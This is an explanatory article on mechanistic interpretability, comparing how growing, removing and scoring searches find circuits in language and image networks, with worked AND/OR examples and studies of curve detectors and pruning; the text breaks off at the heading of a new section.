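# Building up circuits in neural networks by adding components step by step

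## What a circuit is and three ways to search for one

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that carries out one computation, such as detecting a curve in a picture or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a network's outputs by its internal workings. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues laid out the idea in the essay *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that people can find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. Researchers have since extended the idea from image networks to language models.

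Even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections, so finding a circuit requires a search. The search can start with nothing and add parts, start with the whole network and delete parts, or score every part before choosing any. These methods often end at different circuits, and a network with two relevant parts is enough to show why.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function, often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier ones. A neuron's output for a given network input is its activation. If the activation is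 high mainly when the network's input has some property, such as a curve at a certain angle, that property is a feature and the neuron responds to it. A feature can also correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mix of many neurons' activations.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream is a running sum. Each layer takes the current sum as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) writes this as y_i = f_i(h_i) and h_{i+1} = h_i + y_i, where h_i is the stream entering layer *i* and y_i is that layer's output. The input to a late layer is therefore the text embedding plus the output of every earlier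 layer.

Transformer layers come in two types. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then adds transformed copies of what those positions store, scaled by the weights, to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token a more probable continuation.

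### The network as a graph

Since each part of the model takes in a sum of earlier outputs, one can draw the whole model as a computational graph, with the parts as nodes and edges that carry their outputs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, with an edge from each node to every node downstream of it. For GPT-2 small this gives 32,491 edges. Other choices of nodes and edges are possible. A component is any unit that a search may include or leave out, such as a neuron, head, MLP layer, learned feature or single edge.

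A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone proposes as the part responsible for a behaviour or a feature. Researchers differ on how strictly to read "responsible". Hanna and colleagues describe the usual target as the smallest subgraph that behaves like the full model on a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they note that the circuit found will vary with the graph, the search and the test. The looser definition is easier to defend, as the two-component example below illustrates.

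### Measuring a behaviour and switching components off

Before searching for a circuit, we need a number that measures the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides a widely used example, in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary minus John. Probabilities are exponentials of logits, rescaled to sum to one, so a difference of *d* makes Mary e^d times as probable as John. GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 on sentences of this kind, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

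Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it through the running sum. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

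Ablation means replacing a component's output with something that lacks its information, then measuring how the behaviour changes. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output having its usual average level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average output over some set of inputs, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies.
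- Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input.

The choice of inputs to average over matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over their original sentences would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs. Conmy and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), report a further objection that zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce. Resampling at least uses values that the component actually takes.

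### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is the controlled form of resampling. It needs a clean input that brings out the behaviour and a similar, corrupted input that doesn't. For the sentence about Mary and John, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes the model about equally likely to predict Mary or John. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves a component's value, and copies it into a run on the other.

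Noising means copying corrupted values into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it. Denoising means copying clean values into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Both methods detect only components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them will locate components that distinguish the two people, but will miss any that determine that the answer should be a country, because those are equally necessary for both prompts.

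Noising and denoising are different experiments, although they look like mirror images. Suppose that only two components, A and B, matter for some behaviour. Both feed the output directly, and the score is 1 when both are intact and 0 when both are ablated. A and B can combine in several ways.

If the behaviour needs both components A and B (AND), removing either one from the full network loses 1, and adding either one to an otherwise ablated network gains 0 because the other is still missing. If either component is enough (OR), removing one loses 0 because the other still produces the behaviour, and adding one gains 1. If A contributes 0.6 and B contributes 0.4 to a sum, adding or removing A changes the sum by 0.6, and adding or removing B changes it by 0.4.

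Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built these cases in a transformer with only one layer and two heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1 when it is on. Let x be the sum of the two outputs. A following step that computes ReLU(x − 1) gives 1 only when both heads are on, which is AND. A step that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives 1 when at least one is on, which is OR. Passing x through unchanged gives what Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate.

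In a deeper network, denoising one component differs slightly from adding it to an empty circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only that neuron's clean value recovers the whole behaviour, because the value already reflects the head's output. Successful denoising can therefore identify a cross-section of the circuit while leaving much of the circuit upstream unidentified.

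### Faithfulness

Once a search has proposed a circuit, the basic check is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. This is faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean inputs, replace every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, and rescale the result:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean input and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted input. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on clean sentences and 0.5 on corrupted ones, and the circuit reaches 2.9. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. With this rescaling, an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1. The plain ratio would give this circuit 2.9 / 3.5 = 0.83 and an empty circuit 0.14. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues,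 2026) still uses the same form for circuits made of attention heads.

How high the number should be is a matter of judgement. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance. A value above 1 is possible but undesirable, because it usually means that the circuit has left out components that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda regard these negative components as an unsolved problem for judging circuits. One partial remedy is to compare the whole output distributions of the circuit and the model, using a distance called KL divergence, so that overshooting also counts as an error. However, KL divergence is also sensitive to many differences that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

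Researchers also have to decide what counts as outside the circuit. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, and others keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on a token-copying task and found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

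### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness alone cannot detect an omission of the OR type. A circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness score of 1, even though the network would use B if A failed. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including backups. This matters in practice because GPT-2 small has heads that take over copying names only when the usual heads are disabled.

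To test completeness, Wang and colleagues remove the same set K of circuit components from both the circuit and the network, then compare their scores. If the circuit is complete, the two scores stay close for every K. In the OR case, if the circuit is {A} and K is also {A}, the circuit's score drops to 0 while the network, which still has B, stays at 1. This gap shows that the circuit is missing B. Checking every K is infeasible for all but small circuits (26 components have about 67 million subsets), so researchers check a sample. Chen and colleagues use a test that needs less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the network and check that the behaviour collapses.

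Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual check as ablating components of the circuit and looking for a significant change. Ablating components one at a time can conflict with completeness. In the complete OR circuit {A, B}, removing either component alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues instead keep a component if removing it matters once some set K of other components has been removed. Here, removing A after B causes a drop of 1, so A belongs in the circuit. There are stricter and weaker formal versions of minimality, and they differ considerably in how much computation they take to check.

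### Growing, removing and scoring

A growing search starts from an empty circuit, or from a single node such as the output, and adds components. Every component comes from the trained network with its weights unchanged, and every test runs that network with the components outside the circuit ablated. Often the order in which components are tried also comes from measurements on the full network. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, first patches each head of the complete model to measure its effect, then works down the ranking and adds heads that improve the circuit so far. *MINAR* (2026) describes a method that first scores all edges of the network and then adds them to an empty circuit, each with a complete path from input to output, so that the circuit always stays connected.

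A removal search starts from the full network and deletes components. *MechRL* (2026) treats this as the standard workflow of the field, in which researchers choose a behaviour and a metric, fix the graph, then patch components away for as long as the metric holds. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the simplest version in full. It goes through the components in a fixed order, deletes any whose removal leaves the circuit faithful, and repeats until a complete pass deletes nothing. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) uses a more careful version. At every step it tests the removal of each remaining component, deletes the one that does least harm, and stops when any further deletion would push one of two scores below its minimum (0.90 and 0.80). The search then doesn't depend on an arbitrary order, except in ties, but it takes many tests. Emptying a circuit of 144 heads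 would take 10,440.

Both kinds of search are usually greedy, meaning they choose one step at a time based on current evidence, without looking ahead. Trying every combination would avoid this, but 144 heads have 2^144 subsets, which is too many to test.

Whole-network scoring scores every component in one analysis of the full network, then applies a cutoff to choose the circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this approach on a 16-head network that classifies particle jets from collider experiments. Each head was zeroed in turn, and the six whose removal most reduced the logit difference became a candidate circuit for further testing. For larger models, gradients (the rates at which the output changes with small changes inside the network) can be used instead of separate runs. Edge attribution patching, which Hanna and colleagues set out to improve,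 estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

### What each search returns for A and B

As defined here, greedy growth adds the component that raises the score most and stops when no addition clearly raises it. Greedy removal deletes a component whenever doing so does not clearly lower the score. Single-component scoring measures either how much the score falls when one component is removed or how much it rises when one is added.

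| How A and B combine | Greedy growth | Greedy removal | Scores by removing one | Scores by adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | nothing | A and B | 1 and 1: both | 0 and 0: neither |
| OR (either suffices) | A or B, not both | A or B, not both | 0 and 0: neither | 1 and 1: both |
| Sum (0.6 and 0.4) | A, then B | A and B | 0.6 and 0.4: both | 0.6 and 0.4: both |

Greedy growth fails on AND because adding either A or B alone gains nothing, so the search stops with an empty circuit. Testing pairs would solve this example, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and this would still miss a behaviour that needs three heads together. Greedy removal handles AND correctly. In the OR case, both searches return a circuit that is perfectly faithful but incomplete, and which half it contains depends on chance or the order of testing.

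The scores behave differently because the network stays the same from one measurement to the next. Scoring by removal tests A while B is present and B while A is present, so in the OR case it finds neither. Greedy removal finds one, because B becomes indispensable once A has been deleted. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran existing methods on their two-head models. With noising, a greedy removal search kept one of the two OR heads, and a gradient-based scoring method detected neither.

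They also ran the removal search with denoising, which is easy to confuse with growth. This search starts from the corrupted run and switches A to its clean value. In the AND case, this doesn't restore the behaviour, so the search marks A as unimportant and leaves it clean. Switching B to clean then does restore the behaviour, so the search keeps B and returns half of the gate, whereas growth returns nothing. The result depends on both the direction of patching and the rule for what stays patched.

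These distinctions matter only if real networks do more than add things up. Chen and colleagues looked for the gates in GPT-2 small by comparing the circuits that noising and denoising produced. They classed edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. On the name-completion task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, while the OR gates joined heads doing the same job. This pattern makes sense and is some evidence that the labels reflect something real in the network. The method depends on the two circuits being about the same size, because otherwise it misclassifies ADDER edges.

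There are also signs that a greedy search chooses arbitrarily when it meets an OR. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a removal search to extract 75 circuits from five language models for the same copying task, varying how common the input tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeats. Yet connections found in only one circuit also worked on the other inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most input conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They suggest that the models contain redundant routes and that small differences lead the search to one or another.

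*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) requires both kinds of evidence. It accepts a circuit only if changing the circuit's components alone reproduces the network's response and changing everything else does not. {A} therefore fails in the OR case, because B alone still produces the response, while {A, B} passes in both the OR and AND cases. Chen, Yang and colleagues instead add the noising and denoising effects together during the search, which gave more complete circuits with the same number of edges. Faithfulness did not noticeably improve for the greedy search, as one would expect if a single branch of an OR gate is enough for a full faithfulness score.

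## Image features: traced by hand, pruned out and grown from one neuron

The first circuits that researchers described in detail were in image networks. Neurons in these networks are easier to interpret because a person can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and often see what they have in common. Researchers usually try to explain the activation of one neuron inside the network, such as a curve detector, rather than the network's final answer. The circuit therefore has to reproduce that neuron's activations, and logit difference, which is computed from the network's final outputs, does not apply.

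Researchers have looked for such circuits by tracing the weights backward from the neuron, by removing every connection the neuron doesn't need, and by growing the circuit forward from the neuron to the later neurons it drives. These methods address somewhat different questions and treat inhibitory connections very differently.

### Connections in a convolutional network

The curve work used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of where its feature occurs. Researchers also call such a neuron a channel or a filter.

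The connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is a small grid of weights, called a kernel, rather than a single weight. In a 5 × 5 kernel, the central weight sets how strongly the earlier neuron's activation at some position affects the later neuron at the same position. The other 24 weights do the same for the surrounding positions. Positive weights excite the later neuron and negative weights inhibit it. The later neuron adds up the contributions k from all its kernels, plus a constant b called the bias, and applies ReLU:

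activation = ReLU(k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n + b)

The expression inside the brackets is a sum, so multiplying an earlier neuron's activations by its weights gives that neuron's exact share of the total, at least for a single layer.

### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) that a kernel makes sense only if you know what the neurons at both ends detect. The work on curves therefore began with the neurons. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in an early layer called 3b, each responding most strongly to curves at a different orientation.

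Several kinds of evidence suggest that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate them showed curves. For one neuron, which fires on about 11% of image patches, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation. Weak activations were far more common and less clearly tied to curves, but when each case was weighted by its activation, clear and imperfect curves together still made up 55% of the neuron's output. Simple drawings of curves raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness made little difference. However, the detectors are quite fragile, since barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

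The 3b detectors take most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before, 3a. *Zoom In* shows the kernel that connects an early curve detector to a 3b detector of the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. An early detector that fires anywhere along this arc excites the later neuron, which therefore responds to a long curve as a row of short curves tangent to it. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the two neurons are better aligned.

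Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. For example, small upward bulges excite a detector for the top of a circle, and small downward ones inhibit it. Curve detectors in the earlier layers also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but those in 3b don't. The negative weights are a plausible reason for the difference.

Tracing further back shows that simple edge detectors combine into fragments of lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the 3b curves. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the later neuron detects. The ten 3b detectors also have roughly the same kernels, rotated to match their orientations. This symmetry, called equivariance, reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

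The weights shown in *Zoom In* are a simplification. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, and the paper multiplies the two steps together as if that ReLU were absent. There are also many small weights whose role nobody has worked out. In effect, the researchers grew each circuit backward from a curve detector, using their own judgement rather than a numerical cutoff to decide which kernels to include. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) object that a diagram of a few kernels leaves out all the others that lead into the neuron and doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activity the chosen kernels preserve.

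### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their explanation of InceptionV1's curve circuits by building an artificial version. They set the weights using the rules they had inferred instead of copying InceptionV1's weights. According to Olah, the rebuild covers hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program fills in the weights. A short program can set all of the around 50,000 parameters because each rule, such as placing positive weights along a tangent, can be rotated to apply to every orientation.

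The researchers compared the artificial detectors with the natural ones by measuring the activations of both on drawn curves. The artificial detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The match is weaker on other images because the artificial detectors are less robust to colour and texture.

The rebuild shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to detect curves. This is a demanding test, since a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce working weights. But unlike a faithfulness test, it doesn't run the network's own weights. Two different programs can compute the same function, so a successful copy does not by itself establish that InceptionV1 works the same way. The rules came from InceptionV1's weights, so the match in the main pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The copy is much weaker evidence about the small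 weights that the rules leave out, and its loss of robustness suggests that some of the omitted parts matter.

Editing the original network tests whether it uses a component, which rebuilding a circuit cannot do. Olah reports that, in a separate circuit for dog heads, removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

This approach takes a lot of human time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, although they say its basic function was clear at a glance. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well.

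Some neurons are also hard to study this way because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the kernel between them mixes 25 possible relationships. Studying single neurons also gave an incomplete picture of the curve family. The ten detectors left gaps in the orientations they covered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes additional curve detectors that fill such gaps. These appeared only after a second model, a sparse autoencoder, had separated the layer's activity into learned features. Researchers also use this approach on language models.

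### Pruning a network down to one feature

Hamblin and colleagues replaced the judgement about which kernels to keep with a score. Let f(x) be the activation of the target neuron on image x. The aim is to keep at most κ kernels while changing f as little as possible:

minimise Σ_x |f(x; all kernels) − f(x; kept kernels)|

Each kernel either keeps its trained weights or becomes zero. Pruning for efficiency usually involves retraining the smaller network, but retraining here could create a computation that the original never had.

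Trying every selection of kernels is impossible, so the method estimates the effect of each one separately. The score that worked best, ActGrad, is

S = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

where a is the kernel's contribution at one position and ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the target changes with it. If the contribution is 2 and the rate is 0.5, removing the kernel should change the target by about 1. This is a straight-line estimate, which can be wrong when a ReLU switches on or off along the way. Because of the absolute value, an inhibitory kernel scores as highly as an excitatory kernel with the same size of effect. Hamblin and colleagues added up the scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per category, and kept the highest-scoring kernels. This is whole-network scoring, with the target neuron in place of the final output.

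They then ran the pruned network on the 2,000 photographs and calculated the correlation between the target's activations before and after pruning. In the main comparison, they tested 60 neurons in each of several networks and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that could affect each target. ActGrad and two other gradient-based scores performed about equally well, and all three beat a score based only on weight size. A large weight often matters to the network's overall task but not to the feature in question.

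Features varied a great deal in how far they could be pruned. Hamblin and colleagues pruned a version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, that they had fine-tuned to have many near-zero kernels. All 896 features in its last three convolutional layers kept correlations above 0.99 with their original activations when about half of their kernels remained. With far fewer kernels, some features degraded quickly, while others were preserved with only 0.1% of their kernels. For one AlexNet neuron, they reduced 12,864 kernels to 13, and its activations still correlated highly with the original ones. The 13 kernels fit in one diagram, and the thickest connections in it effectively detect a magenta dot right of centre. The image that most activates the original neuron looks much more complicated.

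This tests faithfulness, which the hand-drawn circuits were not tested for, but the test is lenient. Correlation ignores scale, and Hamblin and colleagues took its absolute value, so a circuit whose activations were a tenth of the originals, or their negatives, would still get a 1. They also tested the circuit on the same photographs they used to compute the pruning scores, so a high correlation doesn't show that the circuit works on new images.

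Scoring kernels separately can also leave gaps between the ones kept. When Hamblin and colleagues kept 1% of the kernels in the fine-tuned AlexNet, 5.7% of the circuits had no complete path from the image to the target. That share rose to 29.8% when they kept 0.5% of the kernels and 80.7% when they kept 0.1%. A search that grows outward from a node avoids this problem by construction.

A kernel's importance can also change after other kernels are removed. One of the scores Hamblin and colleagues tried, FORCE, accounts for this by recalculating importance in ten rounds as the network shrinks. It gave no clear advantage, which might mean that such interactions matter little for these features. The researchers also note that each round of FORCE approximates the result of the previous round, so errors can build up.

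The circuit's shape also depends on how scores are compared between layers. With raw scores, circuits for a sample of features kept almost every kernel in the first layer. When the scores were rescaled within each layer, the circuits kept about 35–60% of those kernels. Rescaling improved the correlation for some features and reduced it for others, so the correlation doesn't show which version is correct.

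### Splitting a circle detector

The scores depend on the images used to compute them, so Hamblin and colleagues used chosen images to separate single features into parts. Pruning to preserve a neuron's response to a few images gives a smaller subcircuit that handles those images. They first tried this on a polysemantic AlexNet neuron that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. As pruning went on, the terrier subcircuit lost its response to metal sooner than its response to terriers, and the metal subcircuit did the opposite. The two shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers split the same images at random, and the resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily. The neuron therefore seems to combine two separate computations rather than detect a subtle property that terriers and cylinders share.

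They then studied a neuron that responds to concentric circles. To find out what it computes, they drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations and recorded its response to each. The responses were mostly positive. Pruning for the response to one arc gave a subcircuit that still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A subcircuit for an arc at a different rotation behaved the same way, and the two shared less than 10% of their kernels.

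Right-angled corners produced negative responses at all sizes and rotations. Hamblin and colleagues also pruned for these responses and got subcircuits that preserved the inhibition across sizes, again with little overlap between different corner angles. So the circle detector has excitatory parts for arcs and inhibitory parts for corners. Without the inhibition, it might also respond to squares, whose sides touch the same circle.

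The arrangement resembles the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where matching orientations excite and opposing ones inhibit. Looking at the images that activate the neuron most could not reveal it, because none of them have corners. However, this detailed study covers only one neuron and uses drawn shapes, so it doesn't tell us how many other shape detectors work this way. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) have since turned from single features to the computations behind whole object categories.

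### Growing forward from one neuron

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) automated the tracing. A user specifies a concept with a few example images, and the method links neurons across layers by multiplying activations by gradients. It returns a single circuit for whatever the examples share. Removing the resulting circuits changed the model's output. Rajaram's poster on the method reports that removing a circuit also protected CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from misleading writing in a picture.

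Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, wanted separate circuits for the different concepts in one image. Their method starts from neurons that are unusually active on that image and follows each one forward through the network:

1. Choose as roots all neurons whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset.
2. Take one root and set its activation to zero, leaving the rest of the network intact. Measure how much each neuron in the next layer falls.
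3. Connect the root to every next-layer neuron that passes the cutoffs on two scores, described below.
4. Treat each newly added neuron as a source and repeat steps 2 and 3, until no new connections remain.
5. Do the same for the other roots, which gives one circuit per root.

The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures dependence. Let t_i be the activation of next-layer neuron i with the source intact, and t_i′ its activation with the source at zero:

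d_i = max(0, t_i − t_i′)

S_NS(i) = d_i / Σ_j d_j

The Semantic Flow Score measures whether two neurons respond to the same images. Let T_source and T_target be the sets of images that most activate each neuron:

S_SF = |T_source ∩ T_target| / |T_source|

Suppose silencing a source lowers the activations of neurons P, Q and R by 6, 3 and 1 and raises that of neuron S by 5. Their sensitivity scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so only P and Q pass a cutoff of 0.25. If P shares four of the source's ten top images, Q shares none and the layer's average overlap is 0.1, only P joins the circuit. Kwon and colleagues added the overlap requirement because a neuron can depend strongly on a source but respond to something with no recognisable connection to it.

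The cutoff for sensitivity comes from a statistical method called peaks over threshold, which fits a curve to the scores above a high percentile and uses the fit to identify the exceptional ones. Kwon and colleagues tried starting percentiles from 60 to 95 and recommend 90–95. Lower settings mostly added neurons without increasing the effect of removing the circuit. The cutoff for semantic flow is the average score in the target layer, so a neuron needs only above-average overlap with the source.

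The method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for a photograph of a scoreboard and 11 for a photograph of a window screen. Kwon and colleagues show three of the scoreboard circuits, which they label as the sky in the background, flags and a clock. People chose these labels after looking at the images that activate each neuron, so the labels are interpretations, not outputs of the search.

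Some of the connections are less informative than they look. In one of the paper's circuits, channel 861 appears in four consecutive blocks of ResNet50. The network adds each block's input to its output, so a channel passes forward to the same-numbered channel in the next block almost automatically. We would expect a strong connection between the two even if the block computed nothing of interest.

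### How well the grown circuits hold up

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set their neurons to zero on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. For comparison they removed the same number of neurons at random, and the same number from outside the circuits. The average logits were:

| Network | Intact | Circuit neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
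| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Across the four networks, removing the circuits lowered the logit by about 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits. The appendix to *Granular Concept Circuits* reports accuracy for three transformer-based image models. Removing the circuits reduced average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while removing random neurons reduced it to 72.76%.

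These large differences establish that the circuits contain neurons the networks depend on. Kwon and colleagues also call the circuits faithful and complete, but their experiments don't support faithfulness in the usual sense, because they never run a circuit with everything outside it ablated. They remove only an equal number of outside neurons, which is a much milder intervention. The random comparison also somewhat favors the method, because the method's roots are among the most active neurons for the image, and zeroing a very active neuron disturbs the network more than zeroing a less active one. Random neurons with similar activations would have made a better control.

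Kwon and colleagues tested the connections separately in the last block of ResNet50. Removing them in order of their sensitivity scores steadily reduced performance, and putting them back restored it. Rajaram and colleagues' method did slightly better on this test, perhaps because it searches for one circuit rather than many.

Other evidence comes from a study that asked 33 participants whether the circuits made sense. The average ratings were 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and more than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate. Such ratings are useful if the aim is to help people inspect a model, but participants can't tell from pictures whether the network uses a connection.

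A debugging example is more convincing on that point. ResNet50 had misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit related to soccer balls raised the logit for the correct class, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit related to the dog.

### What forward growth leaves out

The curve researchers traced backward from a detector to the neurons that build it, while Kwon and colleagues trace forward from an active neuron to the neurons it feeds. A backward trace from a car detector should reach detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A forward trace from a wheel detector might reach the car detector, but it would not include the window detectors that also feed it. The resulting circuit shows where information about wheels goes, and may contain many neurons that could not fire on that information alone. Forward tracing has an advantage when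 the final class is not of interest. For example, Kwon and colleagues found a shared circuit for wheels in images of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, which a backward trace from any one class might have obscured.

The scores also restrict what can enter the circuit. The sensitivity score sets negative values to zero, so it discards every inhibitory connection, such as the one to neuron S in the example above. In the curve and circle detectors, it would miss the inhibition from opposing curves and from corners. The overlap requirement favours later neurons that respond to the same images as the source, so it could reject steps in which features combine into something new. For example, the images that most activate a line detector are probably not the ones that most activate a curve detector.

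Silencing one source at a time causes further omissions. If either of two active sources, A or B, is enough to switch on a later neuron (the OR case), both sensitivity scores are zero and neither search reaches that neuron. The gradient scores of Hamblin and colleagues have the same weakness.

In the AND case, a search from A adds the connection to the later neuron. But B is in the same layer as A, so a forward search from A cannot add it. Merging the circuits from all the roots recovers B only if B is itself a root or lies downstream of one. The search can also miss a neuron that collects small contributions from many sources, because its dependence on each source may be too small to pass the cutoff.

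Kwon and colleagues recognise that testing combinations would give a fuller account of causes, and they describe their score as a first-order approximation. Even testing pairs would take a lot of computation, since a layer with 2,048 channels, as in the last stage of ResNet50, has about 2.1 million pairs.

### Edges and example images

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Through Circuits* that circuits made of neurons identify what a network encodes but not how the information travels. They search for edges to remove in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of text tokens. They make the corrupted input by cutting the object out of the photograph and filling the hole with plausible background. The search deletes an edge if doing so barely affects the logit difference for the target class, and they test classification accuracy separately. Their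 circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from learned features instead of neurons.

All the automated methods here also depend on the images that a researcher supplies. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that swapping a few examples for equally good ones can change the circuit. Their remedy is to run a discovery method many times, deleting each image with probability p in every run. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs. If it is absent from more than τ, the method certifies it as outside, and anything in between remains undecided and stays out of the circuit. With high statistical confidence, the certified decisions would be the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of images,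 where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, the guarantee covers any five changes. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the procedure kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. On images unlike those used for discovery, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. The guarantee covers only stability, so if the underlying method misses both sources of an either-or connection in every run, the certified circuit will exclude them too.

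## Adding neurons one at a time to an empty network

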